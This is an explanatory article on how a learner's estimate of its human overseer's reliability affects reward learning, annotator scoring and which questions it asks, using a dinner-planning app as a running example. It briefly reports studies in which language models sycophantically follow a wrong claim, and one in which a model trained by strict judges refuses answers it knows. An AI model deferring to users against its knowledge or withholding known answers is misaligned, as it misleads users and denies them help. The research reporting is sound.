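# How a learner's beliefs about its overseer's reliability feed back into the quality of oversight

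## What does it mean for a learner to have beliefs about its overseer?

Developers often train AI systems on human judgments. People pick the better of two outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the system towards their choices. Because people make mistakes, the procedure has to include some assumption about how reliable their judgments are. That assumption can affect which questions the system asks people next. Some questions are much easier to answer well than others, so a wrong estimate of someone's reliability can change how reliably that person answers.

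The *learner* is the AI system that uses somebody's judgments to work out what people want. The *overseer* is the person, or sometimes another AI, whose judgments train or correct the learner. Technical papers mostly call the overseer an "annotator" or "teacher". A learner has beliefs about its overseer if some quantity, in the learner or in the code that trains it, determines how much weight the overseer's answers get, even if that quantity is a fixed constant set by a programmer.

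### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them a score to maximise. Contractors watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and either picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare. One neural network learned to give higher numbers to the clips people preferred, and another learned to behave in ways that earned high numbers. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks.

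Language models are trained in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a version in which a model first imitates answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of its outputs, which is often far easier than writing an ideal answer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

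Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the choices were made. A learner that assumed every answer was infallible couldn't reconcile two conflicting answers, and answers often conflict. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, cite three well-known projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, although the training treated all the feedback as coming from one person.

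### The standard model of error

Nearly all of this work uses the same formula for how an overseer chooses between options A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · gap))

The *reward gap* is the true value of option A minus the true value of option B. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the overseer picks the better option. At β = 0 the overseer picks at random, and as β grows its error rate approaches zero.

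If A is better by 1 and β is 1, the overseer picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Raising β to 3 increases this to 95%. But if β stays at 3 and the gap shrinks to 0.2, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−3 × 0.2)), or about 65%. So the same overseer, with the same β, can be much less reliable when the options are closer in value.

Accuracy depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a learner can easily mistake a good judge with a hard question for a bad judge. For example, if it saw 65% correct answers and assumed the gap was 1 when it was actually smaller, it would conclude that β was about 0.6, which is too low.

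*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. The formula is the probability distribution that fits this assumption without adding any others about the person. Each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, so β summarises how far someone falls short without identifying the cause.

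Misjudging β does harm mostly when the estimate is too high. Suppose the overseer slips on a question where the true gap is 1. A learner whose estimate of β (written β̂) is 1 gives such a slip a 27% chance, so it can dismiss the answer as a mistake. With β̂ at 10 the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and the learner will sooner revise its whole picture of what the overseer wants. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proved that after a mistaken answer, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ rises. In the paper's simulated grid worlds, overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it, and the paper advises erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

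A single number per person still leaves out a lot. Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator may be much more reliable on some types of prompt than on others, for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes have no preference at all and answer only because the form requires it. In that case, there is no true gap for β to multiply.

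The most serious omission from a single β may be patterned error, since β describes errors as scattered slips. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another language model as the judge. Among the 750 training questions, one model gave twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a strictly set judge rejected eleven of them. On questions it had never trained on, the model then refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it could previously answer. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused ones right, so it had not forgotten them. The wrong answers that a lenient judge had rewarded were scattered, and the model memorised each for its own question and carried almost nothing over to new ones.

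### The loop

Suppose an app plans a family's dinners. Nadia does the cooking, and the app asks her which of two dishes the family would enjoy more. The family rates each dinner afterwards, so the app eventually gets some idea of whether she was right. Her β is 3, but the app does not know this.

1. *The learner estimates reliability.* In the first week the app asks about plainly different dishes, with gaps of around 1. Nadia is right 19 times out of 20, and the app records an accuracy of 95%.
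2. *The learner chooses questions.* With such a good source to hand, the app stops asking about fish pie versus plain rice. It moves on to fine distinctions, such as the same lentil soup with more or less cumin, where the gap is 0.2.
3. *The questions affect the accuracy of the answers.* Nadia is now right about 65% of the time. Her β has not moved, though a long run of near-identical soups could lower that too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists fatigue among the things that make people's reliability depend on the order of the questions.
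4. *The answers update the estimate.* The app sees that Nadia is wrong a third of the time. If it allows for how close the soups were, β̂ stays near 3. If it only keeps a running accuracy, its opinion of her drops, and the next round of questions starts from there.

Published algorithms contain much of this cycle. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm that draws a pair of items, picks which teacher to ask, receives the answer, updates its belief and repeats until it is confident enough. But each teacher's β is known in advance and never changes, so the algorithm updates only its beliefs about what the teachers want. Ghosal and colleagues do estimate β, and they show that the estimate affects both how the learner interprets an answer and what kind of feedback it requests. The effect on requests links the first step of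 the cycle to the second.

### Where the estimate sits

The app's running record of Nadia is an *explicit* estimate, a number that somebody designed the system to compute. Ghosal and colleagues get such an estimate by giving people a known goal and fitting β̂ to their answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) infers each annotator's reliability from conflicting labels, then uses the result to weight the labels in training.

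Other estimates are *built in*, meaning they are set before training and not revised during it. Ghosal and colleagues observe that much earlier work leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors at a constant rate even when one clip is far better. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so their learner assigns at least a 5% chance to a wrong answer, however much better one clip is. A rule that drops annotators who fail a few test questions is also a built-in estimate, but a crude one, since it gives some people's answers zero weight.

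A language model may also estimate its overseer's reliability without being told to. The evidence on this is newer and harder to interpret. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt said that its source had been right on a higher percentage of earlier questions, although they had not been instructed to weigh sources that way. Yet *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced made almost no difference to how often models agreed with the user's mistaken opinion, at most 4.4% for any model. The discrepancy might arise because a track record is better evidence than a label, but the two studies also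 used different models.

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, asked five models to make decisions about people in invented situations, such as how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. Descriptions of the people's competence and integrity mostly moved the models' decisions in the same direction as those of human participants, but the models were more extreme. In the scenario about rating a manager, ratings for high and low competence differed by 3.58 points for the models and 1.57 for people.

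In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such an estimate inside small open models. They compared the models' internal activity on sentences an expert might write about themselves with their activity on a novice's sentences, and took the difference as a direction representing expertise. Pushing a model's activity along that direction made its answers harder to read, and pushing it the other way made them simpler. Mentioning a relevant job raised the user's score on this measure. Gender, race and income also shifted the score, although they have no bearing on competence once job and education are fixed.

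Claims of this type warrant some scepticism. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines an earlier study in which simple classifiers recovered a user's age, gender, education and social status from a model's internal activity, and shows that a classifier given only the words of the conversation did about as well. High accuracy therefore cannot establish that the model holds a picture of its user. Fuentes and Mueller have stronger evidence because they intervened and saw outputs change. Still, all of these experiments concern users, sources and fictional characters, so we are inferring by analogy that a model forms similar estimates of the people whose ratings train it.

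### What good oversight means

Whether the loop raises or lowers the quality of oversight depends on how we measure quality. The most obvious measure is *accuracy per answer*, the share of questions on which the overseer picks the better option. The app could push Nadia's accuracy close to 100% by asking her only easy questions, such as a choice between dinner and burnt toast.

*Information per answer* measures how much an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty, which is separate from how reliable the overseer is. Barnett and colleagues show that a less rational teacher is often the more informative one to ask. When β, the overseer's rationality, is 50, the overseer picks the better option practically every time whether the gap in value is 0.2 or 1, so the learner can tell which option is better but not by how much. When β is 3, the overseer picks the better option 65% of the time for the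 smaller gap and 95% for the larger, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often the overseer errs over repeated questions. The result holds only if the learner knows β, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the mistakes come from a small gap or a careless overseer.

The remaining sense is the overseer's *readiness to notice what nobody asked about*. Nadia, answering her fortieth question about cumin, may or may not notice that the app has put peanuts on the menu for a visiting child with an allergy. The choice model has no term for this because it begins once there is a question. This readiness would have mattered for the lost capitals in Yue and Vance's experiment. Across all new questions, the models trained by strict judges withheld answers they had known at about the same rate as a comparison group trained with random rejections (25.5 versus 26.6 per hundred questions). Someone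 watching the usual totals would have missed the problem unless they also happened to ask about Yugoslavia and found the reply odd.

### Where the loop can go, and whose trust is at stake

In a *self-correcting loop*, a wrong reliability estimate leads to evidence that moves it towards the truth. If the app underrates Nadia but keeps asking her about a mixture of dishes, her good answers will raise the estimate. In a *self-fulfilling loop*, the estimate changes the overseer's performance in a way that makes the estimate true. For example, an app that rates Nadia poorly might send her so many repetitive checks that she starts tapping at random. A *self-sealing belief* is a false estimate that survives because it stops the learner from collecting the evidence that would refute it. If the app underrates Nadia and stops asking her, its estimate could stay low for years even though she is an excellent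 judge.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 simulated scenarios in which a language model must decide when to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The model's choices determine what feedback it gets and can alter how the partner performs later. In one scheduling task, handing over a job reveals how well the partner does it, while paying for a backup guarantees the job but reveals nothing. Of the seven models tested, the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the optimal choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the weakest did so in 56.5%. Some models reacted to evidence about the partner in the right direction but then bought more protection than the evidence justified, so holding a sound estimate and acting well on it are evidently separate skills.

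Nadia also has her own view of how good the app is, which affects how carefully she reads its questions and whether she looks over the finished menu. *Trust calibration* is how closely one party's trust in another matches the other's reliability, and it applies in both directions. Lerman and Dover point out that researchers have studied people's trust in AI extensively but AI's trust in people far less. Each kind of trust can affect the other. After a month of good dinners, Nadia may start approving whatever the app lists first. If the app counts approvals as evidence of her judgment, it will raise its estimate of her reliability just as she stops exercising that judgment.

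## How does a learner estimate how reliable its overseer is?

The dinner app can check Nadia's answers because the family rates every meal. Most learners can't check answers this way. If a developer asks an annotator which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, usually nothing that happens later shows whether the answer was right. The learner then has to estimate reliability from a few questions with known answers, or from how well several annotators agree.

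### Questions with known answers

Developers can mix in questions they already know the answers to and count how many each annotator gets right. They need many of these questions for a precise estimate. An annotator who gets 16 out of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Halving its width takes about four times as many questions, and developers have to pay annotators to answer each one even though the answers reveal nothing new about what people want.

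Getting from accuracy to β also requires the reward gap. Rearranging the standard choice formula gives:

β̂ = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) / gap

If the overseer is 80% accurate, β̂ is 1.4 when the gap is 1 and 2.8 when the gap is 0.5. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, the known goal determined both the gaps and the right answers.

The known answers also have to be right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. OpenAI compared applicants' labels with those of its researchers, and agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. A score like this measures agreement with the researchers, which is the same as accuracy if the question is about a historical date but may not be if the question is whether a joke is offensive.

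### Agreement and the Dawid–Skene procedure

Without known answers, a learner can treat the majority's answer as the truth and score each annotator against it. But a majority vote counts a careless annotator's answer as much as a careful one's. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a better method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had each judged the same patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic, with no record of which patients were fit.

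The procedure starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two estimates:

1. Assume that the current guesses are right, and work out how accurate each annotator is.
2. Assume that those accuracies are right, and work out how probable each possible answer is, giving more accurate annotators more weight.

The new probabilities go back into step 1, and the cycle repeats until the numbers stop changing.

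Suppose the app also asks Nadia's husband Omar and their daughter Lena. After the first pass, Nadia has an estimated accuracy of 90%, and Omar and Lena have 60% each. For one dinner, Nadia picks curry and the other two pick pasta. If curry is better, the probability of those three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If pasta is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Assuming the dishes were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is now an 80% probability that curry is better, even though it lost the vote. On the next pass, Nadia gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer instead of zero. Her estimated accuracy rises, and her answer will get more weight the next time she disagrees with the others.

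Each pass makes the estimates fit the answers at least as well as before, but the process can settle on estimates that fit better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

In the full version, the learner keeps a table for each annotator, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each answer for each true answer. The table can reveal habits that a single accuracy score would hide, such as calling a tie to avoid committing. With it, the learner can even use the answers of someone who is nearly always wrong, by reversing them.

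### A recent application to language models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which applies this procedure to training language models. Annotators can prefer reply A, prefer reply B or call a tie. Once the alternating estimates stop changing, each annotator's reliability score is the average of their accuracies on the three kinds of comparison. The method discards any comparison whose most probable answer is a tie. It weights the rest by how strongly the annotators agree, with reliable annotators counting for more.

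The weighting has a modest effect. With the paper's scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51, so the contested comparison keeps more than half the influence of the unanimous one. Discarding has a larger effect. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the share of ties rose from 12% under equal-weight voting to 29%.

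The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref using direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then measured how often its answers to hard questions beat those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.9% |
| Equal-weight voting | 43.7% |
| Equal-weight voting, minus comparisons the annotators were least sure of | 45.2% |
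| Full method | 46.6% |
| Full method without reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Full method without agreement weights | 45.4% |

Estimating reliability evidently helps here, although just asking annotators how sure they were achieved about half of the gain over equal-weight voting. The gains were also uneven, and with Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the full method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. A better language model is also only indirect evidence that the reliability scores are correct.

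Most scores in MultiPref fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Some were below 0.4, but these mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons. A learner that acted on the score alone might therefore drop a new annotator before finding out whether they were reliable.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave which answer. The researchers used each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in, as though the same six people had labelled all 11,824 comparisons. The six scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. If different people filled the third position on different comparisons, the third score doesn't describe any one person. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the positions still differ systematically in how they use the rating scale.

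The method's largest improvement came on this dataset, with a training method called SimPO. Llama's win rate on a general test rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, but the model had scored 31.6% before any of this training, so the method reversed only part of the drop. When the win rate was corrected for long answers, the model scored 40.3%, compared with 30.3% for the original model.

### Accuracy that changes over time

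Both kinds of estimate described so far give an annotator one score for the whole job, but accuracy can fall as people get tired. Suppose Nadia answers 200 questions at 95% accuracy and then another 20 at 70% when she is tired. Her running accuracy falls only to 93%. Scoring just the latest 20 answers would catch the change, but an estimate from so few answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it would often show changes that hadn't happened.

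*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) models each annotator's accuracy as changing in small random steps over time. The learner keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each annotator. The range narrows with new answers and widens as time passes without them, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a program that ranked the available annotators by current mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy, then sent each question to someone near the top. Across five datasets, annotators made fewer errors than when the program ignored mood and fatigue. The accuracy of the resulting models also improved, but by less. The annotators were simulated, and their moods and energy followed published findings about how people vary over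 the day. Someone using this method with real annotators would first have to measure their fatigue.

### Separating skill from difficulty

When Nadia's accuracy falls, she may be tired, or the questions may have become harder. The Dawid–Skene procedure separates these causes poorly, because its table has just one row for "A is better", whether A is much better or only slightly better. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* states that its scores do not unfairly penalise annotators who received many ambiguous comparisons. This is partly true, because when annotators split, the procedure becomes unsure of the right answer and counts part of the likely error against each side.

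Suppose Omar, whose β is 1, gets only easy comparisons with a gap of 1 and is right 73% of the time. Nadia, whose β is 3, gets the near-identical soups and is right 65% of the time. A method that uses only accuracy will rank Omar above Nadia, although her β is higher.

Whitehill and colleagues addressed this in 2009 in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. They gave each annotator a skill and each question an easiness:

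P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−skill × easiness))

The equation has the same form as the standard choice model, with skill in place of β and easiness in place of the gap. Someone with negative skill does worse than chance.

The learner can separate a question's difficulty from a judge's skill only if different people answer some of the same questions. If Omar also judges the soups, his accuracy will drop to about 55%. Since he and Nadia both do worse on soups, the model will estimate that the soups are hard and that Nadia's skill is high. If only Nadia judges soups, the learner can't tell whether the soups are hard or she is a bad judge. A learner that sends all its hard questions to the annotators it rates most highly will lose this overlap.

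### What choices alone cannot reveal

Even with plenty of overlap, the learner can't determine the absolute size of β. An overseer with β = 2 facing a gap of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does an overseer with β = 1 facing a gap of 2. Collecting more answers won't help, because any set of answers fits both descriptions equally well. If several people judge the same options, the learner can work out that Nadia's β is three times Omar's, but not whether the values are 3 and 1 or 6 and 2.

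Both descriptions predict the same choices, but the difference between them matters once the learner uses the rewards for something else. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the best language model under standard training: multiply the original probability of each reply by exp(reward/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The setting τ limits how far the model can move. Suppose the annotators' β is 2, but the training assumes 1. A true reward gap of 1 between two replies then becomes a learned gap of 2. With τ at 1, training multiplies the odds of the better reply by 7.4 instead of the correct 2.7. A careful group of annotators would push the model further than a careless group who wanted the same things. Developers can compensate by raising τ, but one setting can't fix the problem if the annotators are careful about some topics and careless about others.

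In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved the stronger result that any behaviour is compatible with any wants, given a suitable "planner". The planner is the part of an explanation that turns a person's wants into actions, and a value of β is a very simple one. For example, Nadia's choices fit her real tastes with β = 3. They fit just as well if we reverse all her tastes, so that she prefers terrible dinners, and set β to −3, so that she tends to choose the dinners she likes least, because the two minus signs cancel.

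Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation of an overseer's behaviour doesn't rule out absurd ones. The explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly, requires little more than a description of her behaviour. The reverse, that she wants the opposite of what she does and fails perfectly, adds only an instruction to flip the signs. A realistic account of her tastes and weaknesses will probably be longer than either.

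Any reliability estimate has to rest partly on an assumption that can't be inferred from the overseer's choices. Most learners' designers assume, reasonably, that β is positive, meaning that people usually pick what they prefer. Questions with known answers also bring in outside information, because somebody has already decided what counts as a good answer.

### When annotators share a mistake

The Dawid–Skene procedure also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose Nadia, Omar and Lena each judge ten pairs of dishes. Nadia is right every time. On four of the pairs, the worse dish has a much nicer photograph, and Omar and Lena both choose that dish.

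| | True accuracy | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 100% | 60% |
| Omar | 60% | 100% |
| Lena | 60% | 100% |

The alternating procedure makes no progress beyond the majority vote it starts from. It assigns Omar and Lena an accuracy of 100%, so their answers decide every pair, and it then estimates their accuracy at 100% again. A better starting point would not help. If Omar and Lena are perfect and Nadia is right 60% of the time, the likelihood of her particular pattern of answers is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. If Nadia is perfect and the other two are right 60% of the time, the likelihood includes this factor twice, once for each of them. The false explanation, that Omar and Lena are perfect, therefore fits the answers more than 800 times better, because two people are very unlikely to make the same four mistakes independently.

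More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. With twenty pairs in the same proportions, the false explanation fits about 700,000 times better. The learner needs information from outside the group, such as the family's rating of a dish that Omar and Lena chose for its photograph.

### When disagreement is not error

That example had a right answer, but many questions put to annotators have no single right answer, and Coyne argues that developers often don't make clear what they are asking for. On one view, which Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, so any departure from those standards is an error by definition. On a second view, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. On the third, which Coyne calls authority, annotators act like a small legislature, and their choices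 count because they represent the public.

Agreement among annotators is a sensible check on their reliability when they are applying the designers' standards or reporting facts. Coyne advises against using either agreement or the designers' own answer keys when annotators are reporting a community's beliefs or acting as authorities. If 60% of a community would find a joke offensive, a panel that splits 60–40 represents the community accurately, but a learner that scores annotators against the majority would mark 40% of them as wrong.

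The same problem could affect Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. The method assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, though the paper describes this as a statistical summary of the annotators' views and says it doesn't impose a single correct answer. Still, people who consistently want something different from the majority will tend to get low scores, so their votes will count for less.

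Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why annotators agree so little. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their community's standards or their own. Two careful annotators could then give different answers because they understood the question differently, and a statistical model would count this as unreliability.

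### What language models assume about people

A language model that learns from people may start with assumptions about how rational those people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, such as a guaranteed $5 or a 50% chance of $10, and compared the predictions with people's real choices on 9,831 problems. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher average payout. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rational choice at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48.

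In another task, the models had to infer what somebody liked from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, probably because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally.

Those models are now old, and later tests are more mixed. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best pick is 33. If they all work that out, the best pick is 22, and continuing the reasoning leads to 0. A low pick therefore suggests that the player expects the others to reason well. In the original experiment with students, the average pick was 36.7. Five models that were given a description of those students as their opponents averaged between 2.8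 and 22.2.

The paper concludes that models generally regard opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that models often lose by playing "too smart". But in the student game, the winning number was about 24.5, two-thirds of the students' average pick of 36.7. Two GPT models picked about 22, much closer than the average student. Across the four 18-player games for which the paper gives human averages, 11 of the models' 20 average picks were below the winning number and nine were above it. So the models underrated people nearly as often as they overrated them, and only Llama 4 Maverick picked too low every time. The prompt also described each model as having the same skills as its opponents, so some picks may reflect an attempt to imitate a student.

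Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models on the two-thirds version against different opponents. For 21 of the models, the typical pick was about 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. A pick of 20 makes sense if people will average 30, which is close to the average for students in these experiments. Kim interprets the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but it could arise simply because the models expect AIs to reason further than people.

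These games test one narrow kind of reasoning, and newer models do not always predict people better in other settings. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that the small GPT-4.1 Nano simulated people's security choices better than the full GPT-4.1. It suggests that larger models may give overly idealised or rational answers.

A model's general assumptions about people should matter less once it has a record of a particular person. In Chu and Huang's simulated tasks, four of the seven models responded correctly to evidence about a partner in all 36 controlled comparisons, changing their choices only when the evidence required it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a model estimates how likely reporters are to be truthful. When the game scored these estimates and revealed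 the truth, one model's reliability estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as the record grew.

To interpret a record correctly, a learner still needs to know roughly how hard the questions were, and current models can be poor at judging this. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to sort 1,443 questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard, and compared their answers with the test's own difficulty ratings. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, tended to rate questions as easier than they were and was very bad at identifying the hard ones. The older GPT-4.1 did better. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result from a 1,031-question Brazilian exam, where ten models all underestimated the difficulty.

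Mistaking hard questions for easy ones makes β̂ too low, while assuming that people are highly rational makes it too high.

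## How does the estimate change what the learner asks?

A learner with the wrong β̂ gives answers too much or too little weight. If it also picks its own questions, the same mistake can lead it to ask the wrong ones. In *active preference learning*, the learner chooses which comparisons to put to the overseer instead of receiving a fixed set, so that it can learn more from each answer. To choose, it has to predict how much it will learn from an answer, which depends on how reliable it thinks the overseer is.

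### Information gain

The standard measure of a question's value is *information gain*, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty from asking it. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a comparison, information gain equals:

learner's uncertainty about the answer − overseer's own uncertainty when answering

The first term is large when the learner can't predict which option the overseer will pick. The second is large when the options are so close that even someone who knew the overseer's preferences exactly couldn't predict the answer. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the preferences, which is the only part an answer can reduce.

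Suppose the dinner app is choosing between two questions for Omar, whose true β is 1.

- **Question A** is about two curries. The app thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, with a gap of 0.5.
- **Question B** is about lasagne and liver. The app is already 90% sure that lasagne is better, and it thinks the gap is 3 whichever is better.

If β̂ is 1, the app predicts that Omar will pick the better curry 62% of the time. His own uncertainty then accounts for 0.96 bits of a possible 1, so question A yields only 0.04 bits. On question B, he should be right 95% of the time. The app's uncertainty about his answer is 0.58 bits and his own is 0.28, so question B yields 0.30 bits. The app therefore asks question B, about lasagne and liver, because it yields more information.

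If β̂ is 10, the app expects him to be right more than 99% of the time on either question. It now estimates that question A would yield 0.94 bits and question B 0.47, so it asks about the curries. But Omar's β is still 1, and he picks the better curry only 62% of the time. The app's belief that he is reliable has led to a less reliable answer, and the app will be more than 99% sure that this answer is right.

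The same two questions show what happens when the app underrates someone. For the last two columns of this table, we assume that the app interprets the answer using the true β.

| True β | β̂ | Question asked | Chance of a right answer | Bits gained | Most bits available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | 95% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 10 | A | 62% | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | B | Almost 100% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
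| 10 | 10 | A | 99% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Overrating the overseer loses about six-sevenths of the available information, and underrating it loses half. A learner that underrates the overseer also tends to ask the hard question later rather than never. Once the overseer has picked lasagne, an app with β̂ = 1 assigns over 99% probability to lasagne being better. Asking again would yield just 0.02 bits, so the app moves on to the curries.

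### Volume removal and easy questions

An older rule, *volume removal*, picks the question whose answer should rule out the most preferences the learner still considers possible. For two options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities the learner gives the two answers. The score peaks at 0.5 when the learner expects a 50/50 split, whatever the reason for the split. The curries score 0.5 at any β̂, so the app would ask about them even if it thought Omar's answers were barely better than chance.

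Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical options gets the highest possible volume-removal score, although the answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because search procedures usually settle on another question before finding this one. The same problem arises with nearly identical options. A robot learning how fast to move, which considers any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Under information gain, a pair of identical options scores zero, the lowest possible.

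The researchers compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into baskets. Simulated people with 100 different sets of preferences answered according to the standard choice model. On every task, the program learned the preferences faster with information gain than with volume removal, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. However, they made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than on randomly chosen questions, so much of its advantage in accuracy came from avoiding volume removal's unusually hard questions.

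The researchers also ran studies with people. Fifteen participants worked with the simulated car and tossing robot, and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the program learned from their information-gain answers. The studies did not measure how often people answered correctly, which would have required knowing their true preferences.

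Information gain favours easy questions only if the learner expects the overseer to be less certain about hard ones. Bıyık and colleagues assumed a β of 1, and they acknowledge that the accuracy of their choice model limits the method. A learner that thinks its overseer never errs will assume the overseer is certain about any two options that differ at all, so it will look for a 50/50 split, just as volume removal does.

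The estimate also affects how many questions the learner asks. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that the learner should stop when no remaining question is worth its cost. If a question costs 0.05 bits, an app with β̂ = 1 will never ask Omar about the curries. A low β̂ can therefore make the learner stop early, after which it gets no more evidence about whether β̂ is right.

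### Calibrating β for different kinds of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues studied a learner that could choose to ask a person for a comparison, a demonstration of the task, or an emergency stop, in which the person decides when to halt the robot. Each kind of feedback had its own β, because someone who compares two routes well may still steer badly.

To estimate β, the researchers gave a simulated person four known goals and collected five responses for each. They set β̂ to the value that made those 20 responses most probable, then used it to interpret five responses about an unknown goal. When the person was very unreliable, using β̂ worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true β.

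Calibration was less effective when the errors followed a pattern. It still helped when the simulated person neglected later rewards, but not when the person overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In the second case, the best-fitting β varied from one goal to another, so a value fitted on the calibration goals was little use for the real goal.

Demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback only when β was high. A demonstration can reveal a lot because the person chooses from everything they could do, but with so many options, an erratic person (one with a low β) will often do something that reveals little about the goal. A comparison limits them to two options, which the learner has picked because the choice between them is revealing. Comparisons were therefore more informative at low β, even when β was the same for every kind of feedback.

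### Should a learner err on the low side?

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice to err on the low side when estimating β with three propositions, including that overestimating β makes a mistaken answer more misleading and that a higher β̂ makes the learner more confident. At β̂ = 0, an answer leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged, while at very high values a single answer rules out every reward function under which that answer would have been a mistake.

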